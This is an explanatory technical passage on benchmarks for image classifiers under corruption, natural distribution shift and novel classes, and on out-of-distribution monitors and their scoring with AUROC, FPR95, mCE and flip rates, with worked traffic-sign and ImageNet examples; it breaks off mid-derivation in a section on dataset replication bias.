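# Corrupted, shifted and novel-class image benchmarks for classifiers and their monitors

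## What the benchmarks test

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Developers usually build one by training a neural network on labelled photographs, and they judge it by its accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly. The benchmarks are collections of test pictures chosen or altered to differ from the training photographs: photographs with added noise or simulated fog, photographs collected in another way, and pictures of objects for which the classifier has no label. Researchers also use these collections to test monitors, components that run alongside a classifier and accept or reject its label for each picture.

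### A traffic-sign classifier on the road

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark has 39,209 pictures for training and 12,630 for testing, divided into 43 classes, according to *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021). Developers keep the test pictures out of training, as a "held-out test set", so that a network cannot score well by memorising them. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021) report in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* that the best network of the time classified 99.66% of the test pictures correctly, which leaves about 43 mistakes.

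Suppose a car carries that network. On a clear day it passes a clean German speed-limit sign like those in the test set, and 99.66% is a fair forecast of how often the network will be right. Later it passes the same sign in thick fog. The sign's meaning hasn't changed and a driver can still read it, but the test result is now little evidence of how often the network will be right. Then the car crosses into Austria, which has a sign about wrong-way drivers that Germany lacks. The network still returns one of its 43 labels, although none of them fits.

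Held-out accuracy estimates accuracy on more pictures from the same source. The training and test pictures come from one collecting effort, so the test pictures tend to lack whatever conditions the training pictures lack, and a network can fail in those conditions without its held-out accuracy dropping. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that ordinary classifiers got only around 50% right on the ten largest German classes when the brightness changed between night and day pictures.

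It is hard to predict which image changes will reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *CURE-TSR* (2017), an older test of traffic-sign recognition, severe blur reduced every method's accuracy by at least 27%, while artificial darkening made hardly any difference. From the darkening result alone, one would expect changes between day and night to cause no trouble.

### Changed appearance and new classes

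The foggy sign is an example of covariate shift. Write X for the picture and Y for its correct label. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the usual definition, with "tr" for training and "te" for testing:

$$P^{tr}(X) \neq P^{te}(X), \qquad P^{tr}(Y|X) = P^{te}(Y|X)$$

The inequality means that different pictures turn up, here greyer ones with less contrast. The equality means that the correct label for any given picture stays the same. For example, fog does not change a speed limit of 50 to 80. A classifier can still fail because training gave it only an approximation of the rule from pictures to labels. The approximation fits well where there were plenty of training pictures, but nothing constrains it to match the rule elsewhere.

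Fog is one cause among many. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, also list cameras that start to blur, mountings that work loose and vibrate, and a car built for American roads that somebody imports to Britain. A mere redrawing of the signs can be enough. Maletzky and his co-authors pasted Austrian and German pictograms into the same photographs, with exactly the same noise or rain on top, so that only the drawing differed. They trained 108 networks on 24 kinds of sign and found that the networks coped poorly with a drawing style absent from their training. (They made the images deliberately hard, and a manufacturer would normally train on signs from several countries, so the result is a warning about the mechanism more than a forecast for any car on sale.)

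The wrong-way sign, by contrast, belongs to a novel class, meaning a kind of object that is not among the labels the classifier can give. Better accuracy doesn't help because every available label is wrong, so the only good outcome is that something rejects the answer. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new categories and changed appearance as two independent axes, so a picture can be far from the training images on both, as a wrong-way sign in fog would be. A good classifier labels a foggy speed-limit sign correctly. It is less clear whether a monitor should reject that picture too, and researchers disagree on whether the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) covers it.

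Most of the research uses pictures of everyday objects instead of signs. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as dog, ship and truck. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and its standard classification task has 1,000 classes.

The definition of covariate shift, which requires correct labels to stay the same, becomes hard to apply when images change too much. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), Guérin, Delmas and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. At the last step, some images are so washed out that Guérin and colleagues ask whether one of them is still a dog. If a person could no longer tell, the original label no longer applies, and it makes little sense to count the classifier's answer as an error.

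### Average damage and worst-case damage

Fog, sensor noise and file compression do not depend on which classifier happens to be running. An adversarial perturbation does: an attacker computes it for a particular classifier in order to make that classifier fail, usually keeping the change too small for people to notice. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define a measure for each. For a classifier *f*, pictures *x* with labels *y* from a distribution *D*, and a set *C* of corruptions, corruption robustness is

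$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\right]$$

In words: draw a corruption *c*, apply it to the pictures, find the share that the classifier still labels correctly, and average over corruptions. Adversarial robustness is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big)$$

Here δ is a pattern of small changes to the pixel values, the bars measure its size, and *b* is the attacker's budget. The average has given way to a minimum, the accuracy that remains under the most harmful pattern within the budget. (Read literally, the formula uses one pattern for all pictures. In practice attackers mostly compute a fresh one for each.)

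Suppose a classifier labels 90% of foggy signs correctly, 80% of noisy ones and 40% of blurred ones. If the three corruptions are equally common, its corruption robustness is 70%. The same classifier might get almost nothing right under adversarial attack, and its accuracy there can't be calculated from its corruption robustness.

The 70% also depends on the corruptions being equally common. If four in five corrupted pictures from a road were blurred and the rest were split evenly between fog and noise, the same classifier would score 49%. Hendrycks and Dietterich intend the distribution over *C* to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world, but their test set, ImageNet-C, gives equal weight to 15 types. Equal weighting is reasonable for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't reflect how common each corruption is in practice.

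### What a monitor does

A misread road sign does harm when the rest of the car acts on it, and a monitor is meant to prevent that. In the experiments in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), the classifier's answer is used unless the monitor raises an alarm. After an alarm, a working system needs a fallback, such as a human driver or a lower speed.

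Monitors of this kind compute a score for each picture and compare it with a threshold. Ferreira and colleagues sort them by where they get their data, and there are three places:

- The input. One such monitor learns to redraw pictures of the known classes and measures how far each new picture differs from its redrawn version. A picture unlike anything in training tends to come out badly.
- The activations, the intermediate numbers inside the network. One method records the range of values that training pictures produce and raises an alarm when a new picture falls outside it.
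- The output, meaning the network's final scores for the labels.

*TERMon* (2026), a design for small embedded computers, still uses the scheme. For each image, it calculates eight quantities: two from the input, three from the activations and three from the output.

Reading the classifier's own values takes little extra computation, because the network computes them anyway. But Hodge and colleagues point out that when a monitor is built into the model, its performance is tied to the classifier's. If fog and a clear road produce the same activations, a monitor that reads only activations cannot distinguish them.

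The simplest monitor of all reads one number from the output. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score *z* for each label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed using the maximum softmax probability to measure how far to trust a classifier's answer. For example, a classifier with only three labels might give the foggy sign raw scores of 2.0 for "limit 50", 1.5 for "limit 80" and 0.2 for "stop". The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.22, which sum to 13.09. Dividing each by the sum gives softmax probabilities of 0.56, 0.34 and 0.09. The classifier answers "limit 50" with a maximum softmax probability of 0.56, which is below the threshold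 of 0.90, so the monitor raises an alarm. A clean sign with raw scores of 5.0, 2.0 and 0.5 would reach 0.94 and pass.

A classifier's softmax values are not the probabilities that its labels are right, although they look like them. They have to add up to one over the known labels, so even a picture that fits none of the labels must get a high value for one or middling values for several. Softmax also exaggerates differences between raw scores because it uses an exponential, so adding 1 to a score multiplies its weight by about 2.7. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the maximum softmax probability averaged 91%.

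The monitor still worked fairly well, because the real digit scored even higher than the noise picture in about 90% of digit-noise pairs. Ranking inputs correctly matters more for a monitor than producing calibrated probabilities, and the most common way of scoring monitors measures exactly that ranking.

### Scoring a monitor

Suppose 20 familiar signs and 20 foreign signs of novel classes go through the softmax monitor, with these invented results:

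| Maximum softmax probability | Familiar signs | Foreign signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 0 | 7 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 12 |
| 0.40 | 1 | 0 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen picture it should reject as more suspicious than a randomly chosen picture it should accept. The curve plots detections against false alarms as the threshold moves. Pairing each of the 20 foreign signs with each of the 20 familiar signs gives 400 pairs. The foreign sign at 0.97 lies below 10 familiar signs, the seven at 0.88 each lie below 14, and the twelve at 0.50 each lie below 19. So 10 + 98 + 228 = 336 of the 400 pairs are correctly ordered, an AUROC of 84%. Random scores would give 50%.

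AUROC involves no threshold, but a monitor in use must have one. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of acceptable pictures that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the pictures the monitor should reject. In the table, an alarm for everything below 0.90 catches 19 of the 20 foreign signs but also stops six of the 20 familiar ones, so FPR95 is 30%. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses this definition.

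Other papers use the name FPR95 for a different quantity. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a widely used monitor called ODIN, sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures pass, then counts the unfamiliar pictures that also pass. In the table above, that gives 8 out of 20, or 40%. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports that both versions appear in the literature and that some papers do not specify which they use. FPR95 values from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking that the definitions match.

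A monitor can have a respectable AUROC and still raise many false alarms. In tests by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich on CIFAR-10 classifiers, the softmax monitor averaged an AUROC of 89.3% and an FPR95 of 34.9% across several sets of unfamiliar pictures. This means that when it was set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, it also flagged about one ordinary picture in three. Later monitors have improved on this early baseline, but it is still worth comparing the two scores.

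Another difficulty is that FPR95 in this sense resets the threshold for each collection of unfamiliar pictures, which requires having the collection. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues instead fixed the threshold for ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier so that 95% of familiar pictures passed. The monitor missed 4.3% of the pictures from a set of everyday objects, 11.4% from a set of scenes, and 50.9% from a set of photographed house numbers, so its miss rate varied about twelvefold with the choice of unfamiliar pictures.

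A car's designers can write down the conditions in which they mean the car to work, which safety engineers call its operational design domain. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese sign lies outside that domain for a car built for Europe. A rare European sign with only a handful of training pictures lies inside it, though the classifier may do no better on that sign. Fog is inside or outside depending on how much of it the designers have allowed for. Benchmark builders draw the boundary differently, mostly around existing data sets. A developer may therefore know that a classifier gets 70% of artificially fogged signs right, and that its monitor has an FPR95 of 30% on one collection of foreign signs, but these figures may not show how well either will handle the fog and signs that the car will actually meet.

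## How corrupted test images are made and scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C in 2019. They started from ImageNet's validation set, which contains 50,000 labeled photographs held out from training. They wrote 15 short functions that each apply one type of corruption, such as artificial fog, at five strengths, called severities. Applying every function at every severity to each photograph produced 75 corrupted versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million images. Each image keeps the label of the original photograph.

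### What ImageNet-C contains

| Group | Types in the test | Extra type for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most corruption types imitate something that happens to real cameras. Gaussian noise appears in low light, bit errors can cause impulse noise (scattered specks of wrong colour), and zoom blur occurs when a camera moves quickly towards an object. Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich varied the corruption between images at the same severity, so each photograph gets different fog. The variety is limited, however. For example, YAMLE, a machine-learning package whose developers adapted the original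 code, makes frost by blending in a random crop from one of five stock pictures of ice. Its code lists a sixth picture but never uses it.

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little compression damage. Researchers could avoid this by running the corruption functions on the original photographs, but the project's instructions, copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms, strongly advise against it because everyone should test on identical images. Much of the corruption is random, so two laboratories that each generated their own images would end up with slightly different tests.

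The benchmark is meant to measure how well classifiers handle corruptions they were not trained on, so training a network on the 15 types would inflate its score. In an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they instead discourage it and ask researchers to state clearly whether they did it. Researchers may train on other distortions, such as uniform noise, and may use the usual cropping and mirroring of training pictures.

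The four extra types exist for the sake of this rule. Developers have to choose between variants of a network somehow, and they can do so on speckle noise and spatter without touching the test types. But nothing in the software enforces the division. The package behind PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions* offers all 19 types through a single function, and some later papers describe ImageNet-C as a set of 19 corruptions. (Other researchers have since built test sets with different corruption types, such as ImageNet-C-bar and LAION-C, partly because training data had come to resemble the original ones.)

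### Making shot noise

Light reaches a camera sensor in separate packets, photons. A sensor that should receive 30 of them on average will count 24 on one occasion and 37 on another, and in dim light these fluctuations are large compared with the signal. The shot-noise function imitates the counting. In YAMLE's version it treats each of a pixel's three colour values separately:

1. Divide the value, which lies between 0 and 255, by 255 to get a number *x* between 0 and 1.
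2. Multiply *x* by a constant *c*. The product plays the part of the average photon count.
3. Draw a random whole number from the Poisson distribution with that average, the standard model for counts of independent events.
4. Divide the draw by *c*, cut anything above 1 back to 1, and multiply by 255.

In one line, leaving out the final multiplication:

$$x' = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{Poisson}(c\,x)}{c}\right)$$

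The constant *c* is 60, 25, 12, 5 and 3 at severities 1 to 5. A smaller constant means fewer photons and a noisier image. Before clipping, the noise has standard deviation √(*x*/*c*), which for a mid-grey value of 0.5 is about 0.09 at severity 1 and about 0.41 at severity 5. At severity 5, each colour value can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, and a mid-grey value becomes 0 about 22% of the time and 1 about 19% of the time.

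### Making fog

The fog function first needs a cloud. It uses the diamond-square algorithm, which game programmers also use to draw mountains. The algorithm starts with a coarse grid, sets the middle of each square to the average of its corners plus a random amount, does the same for the diamonds between them, and then repeats everything on a grid twice as fine with smaller random amounts. After rescaling, the result is a map *m* of smooth patches with values between 0 and 1. The function adds this map to the photograph and then darkens the sum so that it fits the original range again:

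$$x' = (x + a\,m)\,\frac{M}{M + a}$$

Here *a* is the thickness of the fog and *M* is the brightest value in the photograph. The thickness is 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5 and 3 at severities 1 to 5.

For example, a photograph whose brightest value is 1 might have a dark pixel of 0.2 next to a light one of 0.8, at a spot where the map's value is 0.5. The two pixels become 0.38 and 0.62 at severity 1, and 0.425 and 0.575 at severity 5. The difference between them, which makes an edge visible, shrinks from 0.60 to 0.24 at severity 1 and to 0.15 at severity 5.

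The fog has the same thickness at severities 3 and 4 but differs in a second constant, the number by which the algorithm divides its random amounts at each finer grid. This constant is 2 at severities 1 and 2, then 1.7, 1.5 and 1.4 at severities 3, 4 and 5. Dividing by a smaller number leaves more fine detail, so the fog is patchier at severity 4 than at severity 3.

### Who chose the severities

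Hendrycks and Dietterich set the strength of each severity level with constants written into the code, and they give no rule in their paper for how they picked them. The constants follow no common pattern. Brightness rises in equal steps, from 0.1 to 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Impulse noise replaces 3% of the colour values at severity 1, then 6%, 9%, 17% and 27%, so the last two steps are much bigger than the first two.

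Severity 3 of one corruption has no particular relation to severity 3 of another, because the levels were chosen by judgment. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet, a network from 2012, misclassified 56.5% of brightened images and 92.3% of images with impulse noise. Stronger brightening and weaker noise might have changed the order of difficulty.

The constants also change with picture size. Along with ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich published CIFAR-10-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel pictures, and editions for other sizes. For pictures that small, YAMLE's shot-noise constants run from 500 down to 50. At the strongest setting, a mid-grey value varies by 0.10, hardly more than the 0.09 at the mildest setting for large pictures. Milder settings make sense because a small picture has far fewer pixels to spare. But severity 5 means different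 amounts of noise on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, and reporting only the severity number hides this difference.

CIFAR-10-C is popular because small images take little compute to process. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote in the 2018 version of their paper that robustness on corrupted 32-by-32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

### Corruption error and mCE

For one classifier, ImageNet-C yields 75 error rates. Hendrycks and Dietterich reduce them to one number in two steps. Write $E^f_{s,c}$ for the error of classifier *f* on corruption *c* at severity *s*, meaning the share of pictures for which its first-choice label is wrong. The corruption error compares the sum over the five severities with AlexNet's:

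$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types:

$$mCE^f = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} CE^f_c$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gets 30%, 40%, 50%, 65% and 80% of foggy pictures wrong as the severity rises, and AlexNet gets 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% wrong. The classifier's corruption error for fog is the sum of its error rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, 265/395 or 67%, which means it makes about two thirds as many mistakes in fog as AlexNet does.

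Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the harder corruptions from dominating the comparison. The choice of AlexNet is arbitrary. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any reference would do, even an imaginary classifier that is always wrong, which would make the mCE the average error.

An mCE is easy to misread as an error rate. ResNet-50, a 2015 network design that researchers still use for comparison, had an mCE of 76.7% in the 2019 results. Multiplying each of its 15 corruption errors by AlexNet's published average for that corruption, and averaging the results, gives an ordinary error rate of about 61%, compared with about 79% for AlexNet.

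### Relative mCE

ResNet-50 is also the better classifier on clean photographs, with an error of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, so some of its lead on corrupted ones has nothing to do with withstanding corruption. The relative corruption error tries to remove that part by subtracting the clean error at every severity:

$$\text{Relative } CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

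In the invented example, suppose the classifier's clean error is 24% and AlexNet's is 43.5%. The numerator becomes 265 − 120 = 145 and the denominator becomes 395 − 217.5 = 177.5, so the ratio is 82%. The classifier still beats AlexNet, but by a smaller margin than with the earlier ratio of 67%. The relative mCE is the average of this new ratio over the 15 corruption types.

Two classifiers can rank differently on corruption error and relative corruption error, as AlexNet and ResNet-50 do on JPEG compression. AlexNet's error rose from 43.5% on clean pictures to 60.7% on compressed ones, about 17 points. ResNet-50's rose from 23.9% to about 47%, or 23 points. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the compressed pictures, so its corruption error was 77%, but its error rose more, so its relative corruption error was 132%.

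These are some of the results from 2019, for networks that had trained only on clean ImageNet pictures, all in percent:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

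From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell by nearly a quarter while relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness "in itself" had barely changed, and that the better scores on corrupted images mostly reflected higher overall accuracy. They found that robustness itself improved only in later designs such as DenseNet and ResNeXt, and that larger versions of those did better still.

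The conclusion about ResNet depends on measuring loss in percentage points. A classifier that starts with higher accuracy can lose more points. If a corruption wiped out all information, ResNet-50 would fall by 76 points and AlexNet by 56.5, so ResNet-50 would be scored as more fragile. An equally reasonable measure is the share of clean accuracy each network keeps. On the published figures, AlexNet falls from 56.5% to about 21%, keeping 37% of its accuracy, and ResNet-50 falls from 76.1% to about 39%, keeping 51%. By that measure ResNet-50 is clearly more robust. Neither measure is the correct one, but the finding that robustness "barely changed" is weaker than it looks.

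Relative mCE also gives heavy weight to corruptions that barely reduced AlexNet's accuracy, because the formula divides by that reduction. One extra percentage point of error on brightened pictures adds nearly 8 points to the relative error for brightness, while one extra point on impulse noise adds about 2. For this reason, SqueezeNet, a small network only slightly better than AlexNet on clean pictures, scored 229% on JPEG compression. mCE is more useful than relative mCE for choosing a classifier for damaged pictures, since users are affected by how many mistakes it makes on them, not by how much its error rose from clean pictures.

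All of these scores are out of date. A later leaderboard in the project's instructions lists a ResNet-50 with an mCE of 53.6% and a clean error of 24.2%. Its developers kept the design but trained it differently. The clean error barely changed, so better general accuracy can't explain the lower mCE.

### ImageNet-P and unstable answers

A classifier in a moving car sees nearly the same picture many times a second, and its answer should not jump about. ImageNet-P, published together with ImageNet-C, tests for this. From each validation photograph Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences of more than 30 frames, using ten mild changes such as a slight tilt, a little snow, or a shift of one pixel per frame. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the answer changes. For *m* sequences of *n* frames,

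$$FP^f = \frac{\big|\{(i,j) : j \geq 2,\ f(x_{i,j}) \neq f(x_{i,j-1})\}\big|}{m\,(n-1)}$$

where $x_{i,j}$ is frame *j* of sequence *i*. The top counts the frames whose answer differs from the answer for the frame before, and the bottom is the total number of steps.

If a classifier labels a sequence of 31 frames "dog" 12 times, then "wolf" 4 times, then "dog" 15 times, its answer changes at 2 of the 30 steps, so the flip probability is 6.7%. Noisy frames do not follow one another in time, so each is compared with the clean original instead of the previous frame. The same answers would then count as 4 flips out of 30, or 13%.

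A classifier's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate (mFR) is the average of its flip rates over the ten changes. When the object slowly changed size, ResNet-18's answer flipped at 15.6% of the steps and AlexNet's at 23.5%, which gives ResNet-18 a flip rate of 66%. ResNet-18 therefore changed its answer about once every six steps, which is often for frames that a person can hardly tell apart.

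The flip rate ignores the correct label, so a classifier that answered "dog" to everything would get a perfect score. It also ranks networks differently than mCE does. VGG-19, an older and larger network, did worse than ResNet-18 on corruptions (mCE of 88.9% against 84.7%) but gave more stable answers (mFR of 66.9% against 72.8%). A good ImageNet-C score is therefore poor evidence that a classifier's answers will be stable.

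### Adding depth

ImageNet-C's fog has an obvious flaw: the map of patches takes no account of what is in the photograph. A thick patch may land on a dog in the foreground while the hills behind it stay clear. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, made corruptions that follow the layout of the scene. Their fog uses the standard optical model:

$$I(x) = R(x)\,t(x) + A\,(1 - t(x)), \qquad t(x) = e^{-\beta d(x)}$$

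Here *x* is a position in the picture, *R* is the clean picture, *A* is the colour of the light that the fog scatters, *d* is the distance from the camera and β sets the thickness of the fog. The quantity *t* is the share of an object's light that gets through. With β at 0.1 per metre (an invented value), a sign 5 metres away keeps 61% of its light and one 30 metres away keeps 5%.

Their blur also depends on distance. The near-focus and far-focus corruptions keep one part of the scene sharp and blur the rest, as a real lens does. For motion blur, they convert the image into a 3D point cloud, move a virtual camera through it, fill in the gaps that open up behind objects, and merge the views, so that distant objects blur less than close ones.

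ImageNet has no depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues built ImageNet-3DCC, a corrupted version of its validation set, using MiDaS, a network that estimates depth from a single photograph. To check this approach, they took scanned scenes with known depth and made the same three corruptions from both the true and the estimated depths. A test network's errors on the two versions correlated at 0.79. This is decent support for using estimated depths, but the test network predicted surface orientation rather than object class, and MiDaS may be less accurate on ImageNet subjects such as birds and boats.

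Kar and colleagues also compared their focus effects with those from Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for realistic image editing, and found a correlation of 0.80, higher than for ImageNet-C's defocus blur. They used After Effects because labelled photographs with real corruptions are scarce. Its images are synthetic too, so the correlation shows only that the two simulations agree.

The newer benchmark's severity levels are based on ImageNet-C's. For corruptions with an ImageNet-C counterpart, such as motion blur, each level was tuned until its average structural similarity to the clean images (SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images are) matched that of the corresponding ImageNet-C level. The other corruptions were kept in a similar range. This makes the two benchmarks comparable, but it also carries over anything arbitrary in ImageNet-C's choice of levels.

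ImageNet-3DCC uses mCE with AlexNet as the reference, and it ranks classifiers much as ImageNet-C does. One exception involves two training methods, ANT and AugMix. ANT beat AugMix on ImageNet-C, but the two performed about equally on ImageNet-3DCC, which suggests that ANT's lead was partly specific to ImageNet-C's corruptions.

### Whether the label survives

All of these scores are valid only if a corrupted picture still shows what its label names. That is doubtful for the most severe corruptions, since Hendrycks and Dietterich describe their severity levels as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing".

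In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) used ImageNet-C to test methods that edit a network's internal values. They dropped severity 5 because they judged that it often obscures the object so badly that classifying it becomes impractical. The accuracy of CLIP, a widely used network trained on pictures with captions, also fell furthest at that severity. This drop is weak evidence that the objects are unrecognisable, since accuracy would also fall on pictures that are hard but still readable. The judgement about obscured objects came from looking at examples rather than measuring how often people fail to classify them.

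Whether a corrupted picture is still recognisable probably depends on the picture. At severity 5 of shot noise, a single pixel carries very little information, but a person or a network can average over neighbouring pixels. A dog that fills the frame covers tens of thousands of pixels and may stay easy to recognise, while a distant bird covering a few hundred can vanish. Removing a whole severity level therefore discards good test pictures along with the bad ones, and keeping it leaves some pictures that nobody could label.

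In the invented fog example, leaving out severity 5 lowers the corruption error from 67% to 62% and the relative figure from 82% to 71%. Unreadable pictures also set a minimum error for every classifier. This has little effect on rankings, because all classifiers are tested on the same pictures, but it means that an error of 61% includes some unavoidable mistakes.

Testing people on the same corrupted pictures shows directly whether the objects are still recognisable. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this for 14 corruptions in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They replaced the usual five fixed settings with a continuous range, from the untouched picture to one with no visual information left, and scaled it by how much the damage affects human vision. This avoids arbitrary constants and can expose weaknesses between or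 beyond the usual settings. They found that networks trail people by more than earlier benchmarks had shown. Some of the strongest corruptions do make the object unrecognisable, but people still recognise objects in many pictures where the networks fail, so unreadable pictures can't account for all of the networks' errors.

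## How test sets with natural shifts are collected

Every picture in ImageNet-C began as a photograph from ImageNet's validation set, so its objects, poses and backgrounds are the ones the original collectors chose. Testing a classifier on other objects, poses and backgrounds takes other pictures. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 classifiers on test sets of both kinds, and they call a shift natural when the test set contains only unmodified images. Researchers have found several ways to get such images:

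| Set | Pictures | Classes | What the collectors changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Nothing on purpose |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 313, of which 113 are in ImageNet | Pose, background, viewpoint |
| ImageNet-Sketch | about 50,000 | 1,000 | Sketches instead of photographs |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | Cartoons, paintings, sculptures |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Only pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong |
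| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, YTBB-Robust | 57,897 | Broad groups of ImageNet classes | The moment within a video |
| VizWiz-Classification | 8,900 | 200 | Photographers who are blind |

### Repeating the original collection

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected a new test set, trying to follow the original procedure exactly. Developers had been tuning classifiers on the same test images for almost a decade, and the new set would show whether this had inflated the scores.

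Recht and colleagues downloaded candidate pictures from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet had used, and kept to those uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's. They showed the candidates in grids of 48 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who were asked to pick every picture that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of these workers who picked it, a rough measure of how easy it is to recognise. The grids also contained some pictures from ImageNet's original validation set, so that selection frequencies could be measured for both old and new pictures. For each class, Recht and colleagues drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies were distributed like those of the old ones, and removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

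Classifiers were about 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original test set. ResNet-152, for example, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. Chance explains at most about one point of the drop. Over-tuning to the original test set is also an unlikely cause. The newest classifiers had the most opportunity for it, so they should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking hardly changed.

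Recht and colleagues then made two more sets from the same candidates, changing only the rule for choosing pictures:

| Rule | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original set (ImageNetV2) | 73% | −11.8 |
| Take pictures that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 |
| Take the ten most-picked pictures per class | 93% | +2.1 |

All three sets have hand-checked labels and come from the same website, but the choice of rule changes accuracy by 14 points. That is more than the gap between the best and worst of the post-AlexNet networks that Recht and colleagues tested.

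### Why the matching went wrong

The original validation pictures had an average selection frequency of 71% in the same experiment, so ImageNetV2, at 73%, should have been no harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching itself had made it harder. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how many people would pick a picture. The correct interpretation of that estimate depends on the picture's source, because ImageNet's pictures had already passed a quality filter while the Flickr candidates had not.

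Suppose there are only two kinds of picture, easy ones that 90% of people would pick and hard ones that 50% would pick. A batch of 1,000 ImageNet pictures has 900 easy and 100 hard ones, while a batch of 1,000 Flickr candidates has 100 easy and 900 hard ones. The chance that exactly eight of ten workers pick a picture is 19% for an easy one and 4.4% for a hard one. The pictures picked by exactly eight workers would therefore include about 174 easy and 4 hard ones from ImageNet, and about 19 easy and 40 hard ones from Flickr. Both groups have a measured frequency of 80%, but a much larger crowd would pick the ImageNet group 89% of the time and the Flickr group 63%.

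Engstrom and colleagues work out the size of this effect in a simple model. True selection frequencies *s* follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters (α, β) for the Flickr candidates and (α + 1, β) for ImageNet. If *n* workers judge each picture, the matched set has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s)\;+\;\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

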